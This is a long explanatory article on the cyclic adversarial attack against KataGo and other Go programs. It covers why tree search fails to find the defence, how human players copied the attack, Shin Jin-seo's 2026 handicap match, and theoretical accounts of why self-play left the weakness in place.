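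The positions also came from an adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final adversary's positions are harder. Wang and colleagues took five games that it had won against KataGo with a million visits, went back to the last position in each that KataGo could still have won, and gave KataGo a billion visits, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. It chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came only from games KataGo had lost, they do not show how often a billion visits would fail in general, but they do show that even this much search is not a reliable defence.

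### Why the search misses the saving move

KataGo's search mostly explores the moves its network favors. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that KataGo has 4,096 visits, that the constant α in its move-selection formula is 1.1, and that only two moves matter. The first move saves the ring, but the network rates the ring as safe even without this move, so it scores the move as slightly wasteful, with a prior of 0.001 and a value of 0.97. The second move lets the ring die, but the network gives it a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.99. Assume that both values stay the same however often the search visits the moves.

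The search begins with the favoured move and keeps returning to it. After about 1,640 visits, the saving move's exploration bonus has grown enough for the search to try it once. When the total reaches 4,096, the square root of N is 64 and the scores are:

favoured move: 0.99 + 1.1 × 0.9 × 64 / (1 + 4,095) = 1.0055

saving move: 0.97 + 1.1 × 0.001 × 64 / (1 + 1) = 1.0052

After 4,096 visits, the favoured move is still slightly ahead, so the search has visited the saving move only once. It would visit it a second time about 40 visits later. KataGo chooses its move mainly by visit count, so it plays the one that loses the ring.

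This example makes the saving move easier to find than it would be in KataGo, because it gives the move its value of 0.97 before the search has tried it. KataGo rates untried moves lower. With the reduction that Wu describes, the search in this example would need more than 30,000 visits before it first tried the saving move.

Extra visits to the saving move would not be enough, since its value would still be below 0.99. The search also has to find the opponent's capturing sequence, which shows that the favoured move loses. The same problem recurs there, because the search uses KataGo's own network to choose the opponent's moves. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it rates a move that tightens the encirclement as pointless, and that move gets few visits.

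The longer the trap, the smaller the share of visits that reach the capture. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, visits are roughly proportional to the priors. If the capture depends on one opposing move with a prior of 1 in 1,000, about one visit in 1,000 reaches it. With two such moves, the figure is one in a million, and with three it is one in a billion. These priors are also invented, and search would need far fewer visits if they were higher, which may be why 5,000 visits were enough in two of the ten positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a later post about the project, Wu says that search fixes a different blind spot more easily than cyclic groups because that blind spot is only two or three moves deep.

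Once the search reaches positions where the network detects the capture, the estimate can change quickly. In the example, fewer than 100 visits with a value near 0 would pull the favoured move's average from 0.99 to below 0.97. This may explain some of the sudden swings in KataGo's estimate.

Search can correct the network's errors only if those errors don't also steer it away from the correct moves. In ordinary positions, the good moves usually have reasonable priors, and a little search makes KataGo much stronger. The cyclic attack produces positions in which the policy and value networks are both wrong. In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that the network misjudges rings because it counts some of their liberties more than once.

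More search can fail to help, or even do harm, in positions without rings. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested a later KataGo network on endgame puzzles for which another program can calculate the best moves exactly. On 22 difficult problems from a book, the network found a correct move 58 percent of the time without search and 74 percent with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

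In one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were all high, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them. In another, only one move wins, but after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move that had started with a low prior. These puzzles are decided by half a point, whereas a ring can be worth more than a hundred, so they are weak evidence of how badly KataGo can blunder. But they support the idea that search helps little when the value network cannot distinguish a win from a loss.

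### More search for the adversary

The adversary gains little from extra search of its own. Against the patched Latest with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More than 600 did not help and may have hurt, in tests of about 150 games per setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy does not depend on looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that its search models KataGo as playing without search, so extra visits refine a plan against a different opponent from the one it faces.

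A more accurate model helped an older version of the adversary. With the recursive search, it won all 90 games in each setting tested. It won fewer with the sampling search, which takes less compute. The final adversary wins so often with sampling that the recursive search made no difference against victims with up to 128 visits, and testing it at much higher visit counts takes too much compute.

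The adversary's defeats also show where its model fails. Pelrine's team looked at ten games that an older version of the adversary had lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let the ring escape, in some cases because it wrongly expected KataGo not to defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have seen the danger, but these moves also looked like the ordinary tidying up of a player far ahead.

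### Why this is not better Go

The amount of training compute alone does not show that the adversary is exploiting a weakness. Wu's original KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, after about 513 V100 GPU-days of training. The cyclic adversary used more than four times as much, enough to train a very strong ordinary player.

The cyclic adversary is not a strong Go player. Tony Wang, the beginner who had beaten the pass-adversary, also beat the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers then put it on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a novice rank of about 17 kyu.

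Like the pass-adversary's results, these are non-transitive. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to a beginner whom KataGo would beat, and no single strength rating can account for both results. A 97.3 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Latest has an estimated rating of 4,500 with 512 visits and is stronger with 4,096, so the adversary would have to be rated above 5,100, more than 1,200 points ahead of the best human. A player with that rating would almost never lose to a beginner.

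The adversary was again at a disadvantage because it modelled its human opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped it win many more games, since its attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. Its games also support this view, because it falls far behind in the opening and stays behind until the capture, so it has no other way to win if its opponent defends the ring.

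## Can people use the attack, and is a program they can beat still superhuman?

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who annotated the adversary's games, taught himself the cyclic attack from those games and then used it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the project, playing on the Go server KGS under the same conditions as any other human.

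Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine handicap stones. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with several stones on the board. Wang and colleagues point out that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained in the style of AlphaGo Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. That is nearly 800 times as many as Latest needs for a superhuman rating.

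The adversary consults KataGo's network while planning each move, so its wins might have depended on predicting KataGo's replies one by one. Pelrine could not do this because he had no access to the bot's weights or its network's outputs. He also did not need many games against it. He had learned a general plan and could adapt it to the bot's moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could work out an attack on an open-source program and then use it on a closed one.

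A February 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, adapts the plan into instructions for human players. The machine adversary tends to use a dead inner group. The post's main change is to give that group just enough room to live, so that the program cannot capture it if the encirclement takes too long. The post also advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even if they would lose the race by an ordinary count, and to ignore many of the program's moves elsewhere.

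According to the post, most readers could not do this, and Pelrine's rank is comparable to an international master's in chess. The recipe requires a player to make a group live under pressure and keep a large encirclement closed.

### Other people and other programs

Other people have since repeated Pelrine's wins. Wang and colleagues list independent successes against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai (a variant of Leela Zero) and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tony Wang said in the LessWrong discussion that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. FineArt matters most for the claim about closed programs, because Wang's team could not simply download it.

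The researchers also ran their adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at superhuman settings. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent, so it kept mispredicting their moves. Wang said that modelling the other programs correctly would have taken a lot of extra programming, and he was not sure it would have helped.

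One commenter took these low rates as a sign that the problem was mostly KataGo's. Wang answered by converting them into ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below an opponent should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of their games. A share of 3.5 percent corresponds to a gap of about 576 points. The world's top player was then rated 3,828, so someone who beat that player 3.5 percent of the time would be rated about 3,250, among the best 250 players in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the adversary's rating would have to be higher still. Yet Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur, beats it.

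With ordinary play, the adversary should have won almost no games. The Elo formula gives one win in 100,000 games for a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent, and the gap between a novice and a superhuman program is probably larger. Wang also reported that the adversary won its games with the cyclic attack. A few such wins are therefore enough to show that the other programs share the flaw, but they are a poor measure of how vulnerable those programs are, because the adversary had never trained against them.

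David Wu checked more directly by setting up test positions with rings and looking at the policy and value outputs of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. Wu allowed that programs differ in style and that some may be harder to lure into building a ring. But he thought the win rates were lower mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo, and he expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently. The commenter withdrew the objection.

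A misjudged position does not by itself prove that an opponent can reach it in a real game. Wang made this point about FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, after a Bilibili video showed both misjudging rings. His team later listed human wins against FineArt, which show that people can reach such positions against it, but the list does not include Golaxy.

### The dispute over the word

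The adversary is not a very strong Go player, and humans can copy its wins. The LessWrong post's author, who had at first assumed otherwise, concluded that Go programs were probably not superhuman after all. The post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, but the author renamed it because readers objected that a game counts as solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go.

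A commenter raised a different objection to the new title, finding it misleading to speak of humans beating KataGo when a training run had found the strategy. By the estimates of the time, that run used 7 to 14 percent of the computation that went into KataGo. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if a player beat Magnus Carlsen using a computer's refutation of an opening he likes, nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen.

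The commenter thought the comparison stopped holding at some point, because someone who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it would have at best a borderline claim to have beaten him. The author replied that a person cannot memorise millions of variations, so the computer has to supply something short and general that the player must then apply to new positions. The author added that everyone would call this a strategy if a human trainer supplied it. But the author conceded that if the computer discovered that two odd opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess.

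The cyclic attack is much closer to a strategy than to the stroke. Pelrine had to build the groups and judge the timing himself, in positions that the adversary had never reached. It is a strange strategy, though, because it works on programs that beat professionals and fails against a beginner. According to the post, a weak player could hardly exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play in this way. Carlsen surely has flaws, but only someone nearly as good as he is could exploit them.

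Another reader asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it used 100,000 visits against him and the adversary had beaten it at ten million. The reply was that KataGo with 100,000 visits is still strongly superhuman, or at least superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". A program can therefore be superhuman against opponents who don't know its weakness and still be highly exploitable. Based on its estimated rating, Latest with 512 visits would win about 97 percent of its games against the best human player. Even with 4,096 visits, it loses 97.3 percent of its games to the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. By the same calculation, Pelrine's results put the KGS bot's exploitability at 0.8 or more.

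These figures are consistent because only the second concerns the worst case. Wang and colleagues conclude that improving a program's average-case performance does not reliably improve its worst-case performance. On this reading, the post is right that a human could beat the strongest programs of early 2023, but wrong if it means that any human played better Go than the programs did.

The programs' record before the attack is a reason to keep the measures separate. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its blind spot for rings in that time. They also believe theirs was the first attack to beat top programs consistently, even when the programs used substantial search, without replaying a fixed sequence of moves. Earlier weaknesses were narrower. For example,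 programs used to misplay ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, and the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening. Developers fixed both with targeted countermeasures.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo beat a later version of KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start and strong play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already beaten it. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he did so with two handicap stones.

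Lantz, in *go lives*, discussed the match with the American Go teacher Nate Morse in August 2026. Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received a komi of only half a point. Morse valued this handicap at 18 to 18.5 points.

The time rules also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo's hardware is less certain. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a news brief generated by a language model, reports that it ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.

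Shin resigned the first game, on 17 July, after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. According to Morse, KataGo's first move was so unusual that Shin took it as an attempt to exploit him. He played too defensively, then tried to make up for it with a fight in the centre and lost.

For the second game, on 19 July, he chose the flying dagger. This opening fills much of the board with a long sequence of moves that leaves the two sides roughly even, so KataGo had less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers and played the whole sequence without a mistake, and 羊城晚报 describes the purpose as shrinking the board. Neither report attributes his choice to the programs' old trouble with the flying dagger. KataGo fought back in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a time that he was losing. He won by 4.5 points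 after almost five hours.

观察者网 reported that before the deciding game, on 21 July, Shin said he planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory, and that he did so. He attacked at move 80, built a large framework of black stones from the top towards the centre, and turned it into territory. Once he was clearly ahead, he kept recounting the score and played safely to the end, winning by 11.5 points.

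### Why the match is not evidence of the cyclic weakness

Lantz asked Morse whether the weakness that Wang's team had found played any part in Shin's wins. Morse answered that it was "not at all part" of them. He thought that Shin could have tried the attack but that doing so would have been "lame", and that its most obvious forms no longer work because KataGo has since trained on such positions. The newspaper accounts credit Shin's territorial play and endgame, and none mentions a ring. The closest hint of the attack is in the DoNews brief, which says that Shin killed a large white group in the second game, but the brief does not describe the group as a ring, and large groups die in ordinary games too.

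The scores fit Morse's answer. If Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained 14 points on him over the second game and 7 over the third, so it outplayed him in both, but the games ended before it could overtake him. Pelrine, by contrast, gave his opponent a nine-stone handicap and still won. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points, which makes that handicap worth more than 100 points.

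KataGo's estimates also correctly showed that it was behind in the games it lost to Shin. In a typical cyclic game, it estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring. Shin started the third game with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. In the second, according to DoNews, his chance never fell below 89 percent, and Morse agrees that KataGo was behind throughout that game.

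There is no rock-paper-scissors pattern here either. Shin is the top-ranked player in the world by a wide margin, so he beats the people KataGo beats. Pelrine would be a clear underdog against the professionals who lose to KataGo, and he beats KataGo only because he knows about the rings.

Shin did prepare for KataGo in particular by studying its answers, and Morse recalls him pointing out errors in its recommendations when he commented on his own games. He also deliberately gave up small amounts of territory to keep the position simple, which makes sense for a player who is leading against an opponent who calculates or judges better. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage lay in judging which of the resulting positions was best. That judgment fails on rings, but Shin did not need that failure to win.

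The match is better evidence of KataGo's average strength, though it may understate that strength. KataGo has a mode for handicap games that makes it play more aggressively, based on training in which one side had more visits than the other. Morse believes the organisers had turned some of this down, although KataGo's strange opening in the first game had made him suspect the mode was on. For comparison, he says that FineArt beats professionals who receive two stones in about 90 percent of its casual games against them, at a minute per move.

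Morse does not believe that Shin could have kept an even game close, although the 7 points of ground Shin lost in the third game are close to the 7.5 points that Morse considers a fair komi. In an even game, Shin would have had no lead to give up in exchange for simpler positions. The sponsors plan to hold the match every year. Morse expects that next time KataGo may have its handicap mode on and be free to calculate during the human's turns, with the handicap still at two stones.

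## Why did so much self-play leave the weakness in place?

Latest had trained on 56.6 million games against itself by the time the cyclic adversary beat it. It may still have misjudged rings because they were so rare in those games that the errors did almost no harm. Or the network may have settled early on a way of judging groups that works for nearly every shape except a ring. A third possibility is that self-play does not lead to unexploitable play, however long it runs. Some evidence supports each explanation.

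### Rare positions and average error

Training reduces a program's average error over the positions it trains on. Let ν(s) be the share of training positions that are position s, and let e(s) be the network's error there, from 0 (right) to 1 (completely wrong). The average training error is the sum of ν(s) · e(s) over all positions. Against a particular opponent, the program meets position s with a different frequency, d(s), so its average error is

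Σ d(s) · e(s) = Σ (d(s) / ν(s)) · ν(s) · e(s) ≤ max (d(s) / ν(s)) · Σ ν(s) · e(s)

The average error against this opponent is therefore at most the largest ratio d(s)/ν(s) times the average training error. Theorists call versions of this largest ratio a concentrability coefficient. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the coefficient is close to 1 when the data closely match the play of interest. If the opponent reaches a position that never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the error.

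Suppose a network is completely wrong on 0.1 percent of its training positions and perfect on the rest. Its average training error is 0.001, and its average error stays the same against an opponent who plays as it does. An adversary that steers every game into the bad 0.1 percent makes those positions 1,000 times as common as they were in training. This can raise the average error to at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the error reaches that limit because the program is wrong every time. A developer who looks only at average training error can't distinguish this network from one with an error of 0.001 in every position, even though no opponent can raise the second network's error above 0.001.

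A real adversary needs much less than this. If the network misjudges only ten positions in a 200-move game, its error rate is 5 percent, but it still loses if those ten positions decide the game.

More self-play of the same kind does little to fix this weakness. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) distinguishes between error caused by too few samples, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and what it calls transfer error, which remains when a predictor fitted to one distribution of positions is applied to another. Millions of extra games reduce the sampling error but may not reduce the transfer error.

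Large rings seem to be very rare. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu roughly estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, not counting rings that are safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Wu found some support for his estimate after KataGo's public run was changed to start a few tenths of a percent of its games from ring positions. The network's predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that rings had been much rarer before.

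Such errors also add little to the value network's training loss. If the network made a 99 percent forecast that turned out wrong in one of every 1,000 positions, at a loss of about 4.6 each, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0046.

Rarity alone does not explain the weakness, though. The bound is only an upper limit, and KataGo plays well in many positions it has never seen. To have this weakness, it must also generalise badly to rings from the positions it has seen.

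### The reply that nobody tries

What happens to a ring once it appears in training also matters. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, data that cover the best way of acting are not enough to learn it, though they can be enough when a single learner faces a fixed environment. Their proof uses a game with two moves for each player. The first player picks a row and wants a high number, and the opponent picks a column and wants a low one.

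| | Opponent plays b₁ | Opponent plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player plays a₂ | 0 or 1 (no data) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ against b₁ if the missing number is 0, and a₂ against b₂ if it is 1. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which game produced them, and its answer will be off by 0.25 or more in at least one of the games, however many samples it has. A learner that picks a₂ because a₂ has always earned 0.75 may get 0 against the first opponent who plays b₁. Cui and Du show that the data must cover every way one player might depart from equilibrium play while the other sticks to it. This also holds when the players take turns, as in Go.

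The theorem applies to a fixed set of data and a learner that treats every position separately, whereas KataGo generalises and keeps generating new games. But one of the players in self-play must still try the missing reply. Both players use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, the side that should attack the ring is unlikely to do so. The ring then tends to survive, and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe. The value network may even be right about what usually happens between two copies of KataGo. In that case, a ring in the training data does little to correct the weakness unless one of the copies attacks it.

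KataGo starts some self-play games after a few random moves drawn from the policy network, and some from slightly altered positions taken from earlier games, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). A method called Go-Exploit restarts games from stored positions that either self-play has visited or the tree search has examined. Trudeau and Bowling proposed it in 2023 because games that start from the opening provide little training on important positions deep in the game. These methods spread training over more positions, but the starting positions still come from the program's own play and search. The cyclic adversary takes more than a hundred moves to build its trap, and a few random moves are unlikely to produce one.

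A program can also lose coverage it once had. Timbers and colleagues guess that this happened to the AlphaZero program they attacked, which passed too early on nearly full boards. They suggest that self-play produced such boards only at the very start of training, and that the network later stopped evaluating them as lost. KataGo also trains on recent positions, so ν(s) changes over time.

### A counting rule that fails on rings

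Wu's comment also suggests why the network generalises badly to rings in particular. KataGo's convolutional layers work on patches of 3 by 3 points, so each layer can pass information only between immediate neighbours. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information along the stones over dozens of steps, which Wu compares to the children's game of telephone.

A natural way to count liberties under this constraint is for each stone to add up the counts it receives from its neighbours. Suppose a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, for liberties further east, and has a free point to its north. It then passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Other counts travel the opposite way. If the group is a line of stones or branches like a tree, each count stops travelling somewhere, and the method can give the right total.

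In a ring, the messages can keep circulating. If the ring has five liberties, a message sent clockwise from one stone has collected all five by the time it returns, but it contains no record of where it started. The stone passes the five on, and after another lap the count is ten. Each additional lap makes the ring look safer.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from or which part of the ring a message had already covered. That is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that the simple method works in more than 99.9 percent of games, so training does little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are not a problem, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings are extremely common.

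The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. In many positions where the adversary had misled KataGo, Wu broke the ring but left the rest of the tactical situation intact. The inner group was still surrounded, but the group around it no longer connected back to itself. KataGo's wrong evaluation went away, apparently regardless of whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

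Wu was replying to the post's author, who doubted that miscounting could be the full explanation because KataGo solves simpler problems with interior liberties. Wu said this supports his account, because KataGo handles interior liberties well when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

KataGo miscounts liberties even though ordinary code supplies it with some of the counts. Wang and colleagues note that earlier programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, and that KataGo uses these counts to avoid the problem. But the counts mark only groups with one, two or three liberties, and a ring can be lost long before it is down to three. In one of Kellin Pelrine's games, the ring still had several liberties when it could no longer escape, and he needed almost 40 more moves to capture it.

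The trouble may extend beyond liberties to eyes. When Wu wrote ring positions for KataGo to train on, he varied the number of liberties in some and the number of "false" eyes in others. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it are not properly connected, so the opponent can capture some of them and destroy it. In a ring, those stones may be connected around the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. To judge the eye correctly, the network must therefore also recognise that the ring is closed.

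Wu is more than 70 percent confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of data are the main cause, but says he may have the details wrong. He did not know whether a different architecture would do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that cyclic attacks also beat a program built on a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause, although a transformer could learn its own wrong rule from the same shortage of rings in the training data.

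*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a distinction that Zhou and Riis drew in 2022 between champions, which beat their opponents, and experts, which play perfectly. Zhou and Riis argue that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming experts, especially in impartial games, where both players have the same moves available. The best move in these games can depend on a pattern across the whole position that self-play does little to reveal. Similarly, recognizing that a chain of Go stones closes into a ring requires looking at the whole chain.

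### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for where in the network a ring begins to affect the computation. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. Using the network without tree search, they fed it pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken or incomplete, and compared the activations.

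In one hand-made pair of boards, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones breaks the ring but leaves the score, liberty counts, status of every group and best next moves the same. In another pair, from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, changing one stone breaks the ring and shifts the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently.

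The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels, mainly M4 and K15, differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave a single ring position to both Latest and checkpoint 580, a later network that had trained on rings. Breaking the ring and training the network on rings therefore had similar effects on these channels.

In two further checks, the difference in M4 and K15 was still visible but fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and changing a stone produced nothing unusual in either channel when the ring was already broken. This makes it unlikely that the channels react to any small change on the board.

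But the problem probably begins before layer 26. The researchers compared nine successive checkpoints, with Latest in the middle, on a ring position. The last two had trained on rings, and they differed from Latest far more than the other six did. For the most recent checkpoint, the difference was negligible up to about layer 11, then grew and became pronounced between layers 16 and 22. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be where the problem starts, although they seem to be the ones it affects most.

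These channels could also carry the network's conclusion rather than the computation that led to it. Their activations change across the whole board, and the sign depends on whose turn it is, as one might expect of a signal about who is winning. The experiment shows that the network treats closed and broken rings differently when almost nothing else has changed, but not that it counts liberties twice. To test that, someone would have to find the counts in the earlier layers, alter them, and see whether the evaluation changes.

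### Why beating the latest copy may not be enough

Self-play can fail even without rare positions or a faulty rule. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays the same move loses every round to an opponent who knows it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, that player's exploitability is 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

The table compares two methods: training against the latest self, and fictitious play, which trains against the average of all earlier strategies. Both start with rock. In the fourth round of fictitious play, paper and scissors are equally good replies, and the table uses scissors.

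| Round | Latest self | Exploitability | Average in fictitious play (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only fictitious play makes progress. Its average strategy gets harder to exploit because rock stays in that average after paper has beaten it, so later strategies still have to account for rock.

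Smaller training steps do not solve the problem. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain that policy-gradient methods, which gradually shift probability towards moves that have done well, can learn to mix their moves, but that in plain self-play they generally circle the equilibrium, move away from it or behave chaotically.

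This argument is weaker for Go than for rock-paper-scissors. Go players take turns and can see the whole board, so every position has at least one best move, and a perfect player never needs to randomise. The rules therefore don't force a learner to cycle between strategies. It can still do so, because no network can play perfectly in every position, and training that improves its play against one style may make it worse against another.

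Self-play can also get stuck without cycling between strategies. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training gives a program little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and works in the same way. The program may settle into what they call a local equilibrium, where neither copy gains from small changes made during training, although a very different opponent would easily beat them. On this view, both copies misjudge groups that form rings, so neither exploits the other's mistake.

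### Do the weaknesses change during training?

If KataGo's training kept returning to earlier strategies, its weaknesses should come and go, and some do. A version of the cyclic adversary that beats Latest also does well against checkpoint 127, but not against the much earlier checkpoint 39. Early in training, the adversary had found ways to beat checkpoint 39 that did not work well against the two later networks.

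The pass attack was also partly specific to its victim, at every level of search that Wang and colleagues compared. They conclude that different checkpoints have different weaknesses.

The adversary can also lose old skills. In 2023, the researchers trained the cyclic adversary further against newer KataGo networks, and its win rate against Latest with 4,096 visits fell from 97.3 percent to 55.8 percent. An adversary may therefore have a low win rate against an old checkpoint because it has specialised against newer ones, even if the old checkpoint is still vulnerable.

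The weakness for rings seems to have persisted through training rather than come and gone in this way. Checkpoint 127 and Latest both lose to the cyclic attack, although most of KataGo's training lies between them. Checkpoint 39 does better, but probably because it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, not because it judges positions better. There is no sign that KataGo once handled rings correctly and then lost the ability.

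### Populations and regularisation

If the weakness remains because a program only plays its latest self, one remedy is to keep a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the algorithm plays members of the population against each other and computes an equilibrium mix of them. It then trains a new player to beat that mix, adds it to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the algorithm adds scissors next. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

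*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that PSRO reduces to ordinary self-play if the game is transitive, because the equilibrium mix is then just the strongest player so far. The adversaries' wins are a reason to think that PSRO might improve a program like KataGo, though it would add little if skill in Go were transitive near the top, as the spinning-top hypothesis suggests.

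League training adds opponents that train to find weaknesses in the main players, which then have to learn to fix them. DeepMind used it in 2019 for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. These opponents, called exploiters, did not need to be good all-round players. Training exploiters is close to victim-play, except that the victim also keeps learning.

Regularisation takes a different approach and changes what the learner is trying to maximise. Rudolph and colleagues give the update used by one such method, magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new policy π is the one that maximises

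average value of the moves − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, which might give every move the same probability, and the second keeps each step small. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards an even mix can make the policy spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling endlessly.

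DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, uses a related method and updates its reference policy as it learns. Stratego has hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's, so the size of a game alone does not rule out the approach. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a later Stratego program, Ataraxos, which combines regularised self-play with search. The regularisation is strong early in training and weaker later. Training the whole system cost only a few thousand dollars.

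An algorithm with a theoretical guarantee does not always do better in practice. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games are small enough that the researchers could compute exploitability exactly. In about 7,000 training runs, PSRO and DeepNash's algorithm did no better than simpler policy-gradient methods, and PSRO usually did much worse. The simpler methods were also regularised, with a bonus for keeping the policy random, so the result is not evidence for plain self-play. The researchers note that they tested only the original form of PSRO, that four of the five games are alike, and that all the algorithms might have improved with more than 10 million steps.

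Populations do not seem necessary for average strength. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game, trained with policy-gradient self-play on four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. But KataGo also had excellent results against people before anyone trained an adversary against it, so these wins do not rule out an exploitable weakness.

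Nobody seems to have tested PSRO, league training or DeepNash's method against the cyclic attack in Go. Wang and colleagues proposed such methods as future work in 2023. A year later, Tseng and colleagues still suggested that PSRO and DeepNash might discover strategies like the cyclic attack on their own and train the program to resist them.

One obstacle is computation, because PSRO has to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem every time it adds a player. The cyclic adversary took 14 percent of the computation used to train Latest, so seven exploiters at that rate would take about as much as Latest.

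The exploiters also have to find the right weakness. PSRO's guarantees assume that each new player is a best reply, but a trained network only approximates one. Wang and colleagues' first adversary settled on the pass trick, and the cyclic attack appeared only after they blocked passing. A league could likewise spend a long time on easy exploits before it found the cyclic attack.

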